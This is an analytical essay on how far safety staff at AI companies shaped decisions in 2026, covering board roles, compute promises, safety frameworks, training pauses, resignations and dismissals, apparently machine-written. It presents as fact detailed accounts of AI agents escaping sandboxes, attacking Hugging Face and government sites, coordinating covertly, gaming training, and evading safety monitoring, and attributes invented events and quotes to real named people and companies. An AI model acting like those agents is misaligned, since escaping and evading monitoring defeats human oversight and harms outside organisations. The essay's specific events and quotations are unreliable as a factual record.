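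In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

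Christiano has been far more candid than most of the tobacco industry's scientific advisers, who stayed silent. If OpenAI's lobbyists ever cite him as proof that the company is safe, a legislator's aide can find his own statements and quote them in reply.

But many people will hear that a respected critic has joined OpenAI's board and never read the disclaimer in his post. 80,000 Hours had a similar problem after the 2024 departures from OpenAI. When the person who ran its job board explained that listing a job didn't endorse the employer, critics replied that readers would take it as an endorsement anyway. In the coin-jar experiment, even people who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest didn't discount the advice enough.

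Christiano also wrote in the same post that he was encouraged that OpenAI's leaders and the rest of the board were taking these issues seriously. He may well be right, and it would have been odd to hide his view, but a reader could reasonably come away thinking better of OpenAI.

Even readers who believe Christiano's disclaimer can take his appointment as some evidence that OpenAI is careful, because OpenAI chose him, and a careless company would probably be less keen to have a director who might object in public. His decision to accept is not evidence either way if he would join a careless company as readily as a careful one, because there is more to fix there.

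An experiment could show how well such disclaimers work. Researchers could tell one group that a well-known critic had joined a company's board, give a second group the same news with a disclaimer, and tell a third group nothing about the board. If the first two groups trusted the company equally, and more than the third, the disclaimer would have failed.

Employing safety staff would affect trust less if outsiders judged companies by verifiable behaviour, as some already try to do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with external testers. So safety staff can improve a company's public grade through their work, without anyone having to trust them personally. But a wide range of tests doesn't show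 that the results change any launches. The institute also isn't neutral, since its chair and chief executive both signed the statement against Anthropic.

### Taking trust back

A respected insider may later be able to damage a company by resigning or criticising it in public. Suppose that five of the 95 careful imaginary companies with a safety team lose a respected safety leader in protest, as do 40 of the 80 careless ones with a team. Only five of the 45 companies with a protest are careful, so an outsider who sees a protest should lower their estimate of the chance that the company is careful from 54% to 11%. Executives who understand this have a reason to listen to the insider before they leave.

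An insider whose departure would warn people about a company can't easily disclaim the endorsement that his presence implies. Of the 130 companies whose safety leader stays, 90 (69%) are careful. If people believe that Christiano would leave a careless company, each month he stays will reassure them, whatever he wrote when he joined.

Withdrawing trust also works poorly once a company has used it to raise money and hire staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Yet 12 days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the shares were more than a quarter above their offer price. Investors plainly didn't need the critics' approval, though the shares might have been higher without the criticism. The sympathisers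 who funded the early rounds had far more power over the company before they invested.

Executives can also dispute what a departure means. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety in September 2026, Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that almost immediately, according to Nate Soares, one of the signatories, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). A former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement might not have been free to respond.

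An insider's threat to withdraw trust can therefore influence a company only if the insider is free to explain why they left and the company needs the trust of people who would believe them. It would also help if the insider said in advance what would make them leave. Christiano told outsiders how to judge OpenAI, but he didn't say what it would have to do, or fail to do, for him to leave its board.

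## What safety teams at AI companies have won and lost

Christiano asked the world to judge AI companies by behaviour it can verify. The most useful behaviour is what a company does when safety conflicts with speed or revenue, and there have been enough such conflicts since 2023 to compare. For each one, an outsider would want to know what the safety staff wanted, what power they had, what the company did and what it gave up as a result. It is usually hardest to find out whether the staff made any difference, because a company that slows down for other reasons may still credit its safety team.

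### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher.

The team needed chips because its researchers tested their ideas by training models. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share. It had to rely instead on a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders also repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to Quartz.

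The promise was vague enough to be hard to enforce. One person said OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The promise also covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and 300,000 a year later (these figures are invented), the 5% reading would give the team 5,000 chips a year, less than 2% of the later total. A New Yorker investigation put the team's real share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. So the low percentage doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, although people who knew the team thought it had.

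By refusing the safety team's requests for chips, OpenAI kept more for its other work, and it faced no public consequences for nearly a year. The team could get the chips only by asking executives. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported.

This is the clearest defeat on record, because the staff wanted something specific that their employer had publicly promised. But most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company has seen the budgets.

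### What became of OpenAI's other safety teams

OpenAI kept reorganising. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small "mission alignment" team and hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

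When a company closes its safety team and moves the researchers to the team that trains the models, they may gain influence, because everyone else could ignore a separate group. But outsiders can no longer tell how many people or chips the company devotes to safety, and any promise it made to the old team tends to lapse.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, produced some of the best evidence of how much power the company's safety reviewers had. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about a lapse involving the Deployment Safety Board, which reviews the company's models before launch. She said the model in question didn't present a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low. AI Directory reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told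 her a new model didn't need the board's review.

Both women had left OpenAI and were giving evidence in a bitter lawsuit, so their accounts may be one-sided. If they are right, the board's formal power mattered less than it seemed, because the board could review a model only if someone submitted it.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much stronger formal powers. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee and the full board could together delay a release until the leaders had dealt with the committee's concerns.

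Regulators then made this arrangement harder to undo. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a more conventional company controlled by a non-profit, in return for commitments. The committee now belongs to the non-profit and can order safety measures, including halting a release. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair must stay off the company's board, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that a second non-profit director must also be off that board within a year.

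Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two release delays, and that on many other occasions a model had come out later because the committee had asked for more data. He also said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

Kolter was under oath, which makes his testimony better evidence than a press release. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they didn't mind.

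It is also unclear how much safety staff contributed to the two delays. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company's leaders for briefings. An evaluator who finds an alarming result could have a lot of influence if the result reaches Kolter intact, but very little if her managers tone it down first. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff to check the briefings.

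Another gap is that some of the worst dangers now arise before a release. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines which "safety and security" decisions the committee can block, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have stopped the tests that went wrong in summer 2026. They also can't tell whether anybody told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI (2026) said the committee would oversee the review afterwards.

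### How safety frameworks spread

The main gain credited to safety staff is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause developing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next level of capability.

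Anthropic's example probably influenced its rivals, but governments were also pressing them. Before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Meta and xAI didn't publish theirs until 2025, and the promise is a better explanation for those two frameworks than Anthropic's example. Staff at Anthropic and outside researchers at METR had worked out what a framework might contain, so governments had something concrete to ask for.

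The frameworks then influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This may be safety staff's most durable win, since a company can't repeal a law when it becomes inconvenient. But a framework is easy to publish and becomes burdensome only when a model crosses one of its thresholds, and by then the company may have rewritten it.

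### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, which dropped the promise to stop on its own. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A board member preferred responding flexibly to binding the company to a rule in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

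Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. According to Anthropic's own list, the company had issued three more versions by the end of May, so anyone who wanted to hold it to its rules had to read four versions in about three months.

Critics saw a broken commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong. He reported that some observers now considered safety commitments from any AI company worthless. They doubted that anybody else would make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep one.

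The critics have a good point that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in just the situation it was supposed to cover. Such a promise matters most when rivals are racing ahead, because a company hardly needs one when it would lose little by stopping.

A strict rule can fail quietly because it gives everyone involved a strong reason to decide that each new model falls just below the threshold. Evaluators may then defend a doubtful result instead of describing the danger frankly. A weaker policy that a company follows could be safer than a strict one that doesn't affect its decisions, although the company would say this whether or not it was true.

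It is also unclear whether the safety staff lost. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't name a test result that would make him stop developing a model, which suggests that at least one person there who cares about the risk distrusted fixed triggers. Others may have argued for keeping the promise, but there is no public record of how many did or whether they could have blocked the change.

OpenAI also weakened its promises in a less noticeable way. In May 2026 it published a second framework to comply with the new laws in California and Europe. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework covers less than OpenAI's main one. It mostly applies to models that outsiders can use, leaves out the commitment to stop development at critical levels of capability, and makes consulting outside experts optional. OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the second framework, but not for breaking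 stricter promises that appear only in the main one. The law therefore made some voluntary promises binding, but also gave OpenAI a reason to promise less.

### Models that companies held back

Safety frameworks sometimes work as intended. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its evaluators couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so the company launched it with stronger security and filters that blocked dangerous requests. These safeguards used some computing power and annoyed some users. The staff's role here is fairly clear, because their test results triggered a rule that the company had already written.

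In April 2026 Anthropic went further and kept a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at hacking. It still gave selected partners access and kept building models. By August it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos Preview's successor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Withholding a model from customers protects people from criminals who would misuse it, but does much less to stop the model itself from doing something harmful inside the company.

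OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of staff stopping a launch. On 28 September 2026 the company said it was holding the model back because of concerns its researchers had raised (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wasn't satisfied that it would stay within its instructions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty.

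The company gave up an October launch, but its customers still had a product because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. It also had other reasons to be careful, since it had just disclosed that its AI agents had misbehaved on government websites, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The researchers' results may have been bad enough to stop the launch at any time. But it is easier to stop a launch when the company's president, Greg Brockman, would otherwise have to defend it at the White House, and nobody can say whether the same results would have been enough six months earlier.

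### Why OpenAI paused training

The largest concessions to safety came after models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was testing some of its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) in sandboxes, digital environments closed off from the internet. From May 2026, agents in different sandboxes exchanged messages through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but didn't understand what it meant.

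On 27 June, the staff responding to suspicious activity connected it to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

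Giving more power to the staff who handled the warning signs might not have prevented this, because they misjudged the danger themselves. OpenAI's monitors for reading the models' reasoning also weren't running on these tests. But staff had warned about smaller problems, and one employee said related incidents had been happening for a while.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

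OpenAI also changed the default response to a security alarm. If its monitoring system now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, responders had to decide that the tests were dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

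The new protections soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but Trump said the country wouldn't, so OpenAI wasn't obeying an order.

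A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. A pause in training could free chips for paying customers. This may have made the second pause easier, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI spent so much on monitoring, or why both pauses came so soon after an agent had escaped.

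### Anthropic's pause and what came before it

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests because an outside contractor had left an internet connection open. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model.

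Anthropic then paused some tests of hacking ability, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, which suggests that a written promise isn't always necessary. But that promise was to stop before a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards, and this pause came after the safeguards had failed.

Some people in the industry credited the pauses at both companies to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a commentator who asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter. The incidents had also prompted the letter, so they could have led to the pauses without it. The letter may still have helped executives justify losing several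 weeks. Pausing at around the same time probably helped too, because neither of the two leading companies had to let the other get far ahead.

Better evidence for the influence of safety staff comes from earlier in the year, when there was no scandal to react to. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described three decisions:

- In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had started to game its training, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer.
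- In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of them and took those out until somebody had fixed them.
- Also in April, its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features.

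The security team's effort took priority over other work, including research, and each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old job. Few safety staff have had that much authority. It helped that the company had reason of its own to worry about theft, since Mythos was a tempting target for well-funded attackers. An alignment researcher who wanted 150 engineers for a problem that threatened only the public might not have got them.

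Anthropic admitted that even this effort had mostly neglected tests run by outside partners, where the summer's incidents happened. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in training.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about safety staff at the other large companies. Google DeepMind has a framework, and its chief executive shares Anthropic's doubts about slowing down alone, but the public knows of few cases in which its safety staff changed a launch. Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety. But when OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell, she agreed that in her "speculative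 opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

A lack of known conflicts could mean that these companies settle them quietly, that their staff rarely object, or that nobody has leaked or sued. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI comes from former employees and a trial, so a company with fewer such sources may look better or worse than it deserves.

### What probably caused each decision

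| Decision | What staff wanted | Power they had | Cost to the company | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds computing power, 2023–24 | The promised 20% | They could ask executives | Little at first | Executives' other priorities |
| OpenAI's committee requests two delays, by May 2026 | Unknown | The committee could block a release | Unknown | The committee |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February 2026 | Unclear, and perhaps divided | Unclear | Critics' trust | Competition |
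| Anthropic discards training and freezes changes, February and April 2026 | To remove tasks that taught models to cheat | Apparently enough to stop the work | Three days of training, then a month without changes | Safety staff |
| OpenAI pauses training, July and September 2026 | Some had raised smaller incidents | Little until the new alarm rule | Weeks of delay and about 20% more computing on monitored work | Agents' escapes and the publicity |
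| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Many wanted a way to slow the whole industry | Unclear | Several weeks of some training | Incidents at both companies |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | To hold the model back | Their tests informed the decision | An October launch | Test results, soon after a scandal |

Staff seem to have done best when they controlled the work directly, as Anthropic's training and security teams did, or when a public failure had already frightened the company's leaders. They did worst when they needed a share of a scarce resource and had only a promise that they would get it. This fits the research on sustainability officers, who seemed better at preventing embarrassing conduct than at getting a company to do something good. But the table has only seven rows, and outsiders learned about most of these cases in ways that could mislead.

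### Harms that did not happen

When safety staff prevent a disaster, no one sees it. If Anthropic's April freeze prevented one, the month without changes will still look like a waste. Anthropic said only that its work on training tasks "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents", and the record alone doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Anthropic did try to find out what would have happened otherwise. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that staff had flagged because models could cheat on them. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its released models, and none behaved as badly.

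This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of safety work prevents serious misbehaviour, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Without the safety staff, the flawed tasks would have been a small part of a much larger mix, and product engineers might have removed some of them anyway because a model that cheats is annoying to use. Anthropic also designed, ran and chose to publish the experiment itself, just after its models' behaviour had embarrassed the company.

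Companies also choose which of their successes to describe. Suppose the safety staff at each of two companies make 50 requests in a year. One company grants 40 and the other grants five, and each writes a blog post about its best five. An outsider would read about five successes at each company and couldn't tell from the posts that one had granted eight times as many requests.

Admitting failures makes a company's account more believable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the 186 pages that Anthropic published in August 2026 because the company revealed alarming facts it didn't have to disclose, provided it wasn't leaving out the worst of them. Outsiders can't check that, and a company could hide one terrible result by disclosing a dozen moderately bad ones.

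Some successes stay secret too. A company may not want customers to know that a model they are waiting for has failed a test, or investors to know that a committee can delay its products. The public learned of the Safety and Security Committee's two formal delays because Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter had to testify.

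## What happens when staff speak out or resign

Safety staff can tell the public about a conflict with their employer without waiting for a lawsuit. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, two employees warned the public as they left OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The companies changed a good deal over the following months, but much of that might have happened anyway.

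### Hirschman on leaving and objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and object, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but it doesn't show managers what they did wrong. Voice does, but it takes more effort and managers can ignore it.

Managers are less likely to ignore someone who may leave. Suppose six researchers ask for a delay that would cost their company $20 million, and losing all six would cost it $50 million. Refusing has an expected cost of $5 million if executives see a 10% chance that all six will resign over it, and $30 million if they see a 60% chance, so the delay is cheaper only in the second case. Executives who know that the researchers would forfeit millions in unvested shares will probably put the chance nearer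 10%.

The strength of a threat to resign also depends on how much the company would miss the person making it. A researcher who makes models more capable may have more bargaining power over safety than an evaluator, because the next model would be worse without the researcher. An executive who finds the evaluators a nuisance might not mind losing them if they leave without criticizing the company publicly.

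But leaving can weaken the voice of the people who stay. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways remained bad even though customers could use lorries instead. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. The railways had public money to fall back on, so losing customers didn't force them to improve. An AI company with plenty of investors and job applicants could similarly lose its most worried researchers without being forced to change.

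Dissenters who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their jobs in the hope of influencing it. Colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters. Everyone knew what they would say, so nobody had to take it seriously, and the others could feel they had heard both sides. By making clear that they would stay, the doubters gave up their strongest means of influence, the threat to resign in protest.

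AI staff also can't escape their employer's product by resigning. An unhappy railway customer can stop taking the train, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in a world with its models. Hirschman expected people in this position to keep objecting after they leave.

### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest, but within three months Google had dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with her, for allegedly breaking its rules on confidential files. The paper was published anyway. The resignations at OpenAI in May 2024 had a better outcome. Jan Leike, one of those who left, wrote that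 safety had taken second place to products, and within two weeks OpenAI set up the committee that later gained the power to halt releases. The resignations may not have been the only cause, because there was also an outcry over OpenAI's exit agreements in those two weeks.

### A letter that chief executives signed

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories thought that automated AI development, in which AI is used to do AI research, could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also thought that competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down alone.

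The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter's website lists 1,171, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,300 by September.

The signatories didn't ask their employers for anything or ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. An employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her boss, which took no courage and reveals little about whether she would oppose him. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

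But there is a good reason to address a government: one of the missing tools might be a way for American and Chinese companies to check that neither side is secretly training a larger model. No company could set that up by itself, however sincere its chief executive.

The US government did little about the request over the next two months. In mid-September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

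The letter had more visible effects inside the industry. It popularised the word "pacing", which OpenAI then used in the title of its account of its first training pause. It may also have helped executives justify their companies' training pauses. Schulman thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure. An executive who privately wants to slow down may be afraid to suggest it until he knows that his rivals' chief scientists agree.

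### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He had researched how to train models, rather than working as safety staff, and over three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic he had helped build the technology he warned about.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

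Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, and an employer can suggest that a former employee is bitter or out of touch. This time, two senior people still at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right that staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said researchers could "nudge" models towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

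Hirschman mostly treated exit as weakening voice, but here one person's exit gave his colleagues an occasion to speak. It also made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon's description of its staff. But Hubinger and Marks were confirming how dangerous the technology was, and Anthropic had said alarming things about AI for years. They didn't ask the company to stop training a particular model.

Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in Congress in the week after Coxon and others spoke out, and thought the warnings had revived older proposals, such as a bill requiring AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

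Coxon was probably less influential than the timing suggests. On 10 September, three days after his announcement, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Senators rarely negotiate a bill in three days, so work on this one almost certainly began before he resigned. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill to assess and monitor AI systems, they gave the recent hacking by AI agents as their reason.

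The momentum didn't last either, though a hundred million people had seen Coxon's warning. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before the November election, and by 29 September the Senate talks had stopped, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said the parties had not agreed on the bill, a disagreement that only the senators could settle.

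Coxon had a clearer effect in New York City, where the council was considering a package of AI safety bills. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked him to appear at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). She had little reason to invite him before he resigned. The hearing let lawmakers question someone who had worked at two of the companies and no longer worked for either.

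That month, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down and said outside evaluators such as METR could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. He made the promise five days after Coxon's announcement, but also about two weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. METR's staff had just spent six days in OpenAI's offices, so the promise looks more like an extension of that arrangement than a reply to Coxon.

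### David Robinson and trial and error

David Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In early October he announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But he objected to the company's method, because OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach is bound to produce failures, and that they become more serious as models become more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during tests.

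This argument is better than it may sound, because most good software is made by trial and error. A company releases something, finds out what breaks and fixes it the next day. This only works when people can survive the failures and learn from them. The attack on Hugging Face was that kind of failure, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, there might be no second try. Nuclear operators have to show that a reactor is safe before starting it for the same reason.

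OpenAI could reply that nobody knows how to prove a model safe in advance, so a nuclear standard would amount to a ban. If so, Robinson's argument still holds, but he is asking for much more than better safeguards.

It is hard to find anything that changed because he left. OpenAI had already cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and tightened its alarm rules. But his departure may have been a loss for the company, because he had worked on telling outsiders what it knew about its models, and his successor may be less willing to argue for including an unflattering sentence.

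### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. She had also coined the term "pacing" as the July letter used it.

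The most damaging claim was that the researchers had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes the claim to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Reports didn't identify the information or the organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the Journal didn't connect the dismissals with the METR investigation.

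A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they didn't believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also said that the company had been making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in force at the time. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

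| Claim | Source | What the other side says |
|---|---|---|
| The three broke rules on sensitive information | OpenAI, on the record | They say they acted within its norms at the time |
| They passed confidential information to an outside safety group | Unnamed people, through the Wall Street Journal | They say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he communicated with METR | Korbak, who says OpenAI told him so verbally | OpenAI has given no specific reason |
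| OpenAI dismissed Wang for accessing an executive's email | Wang, who says OpenAI gave her this reason | She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by accident |
| The three leaked a story about monitoring OpenAI's Astra models | Rumour | They deny it and say the story harmed their work |

An outsider can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and safety staff hold some of the most dangerous ones. It may also have legal reasons not to publish the details. But because OpenAI hasn't said what the three did wrong, their former colleagues have to guess which conversations might get them dismissed. The three wrote that people at OpenAI were now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the dismissals are unlikely to have made anyone more willing to speak.

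The guess is difficult for an evaluator. Talking to outside investigators was part of Korbak's job, and he could hardly have helped METR without discussing things that OpenAI wouldn't want in a newspaper. An evaluator given the same task now might answer METR's questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. METR's report would then be less useful, even though nobody had suppressed anything.

### Who deserves credit for OpenAI's November proposal?

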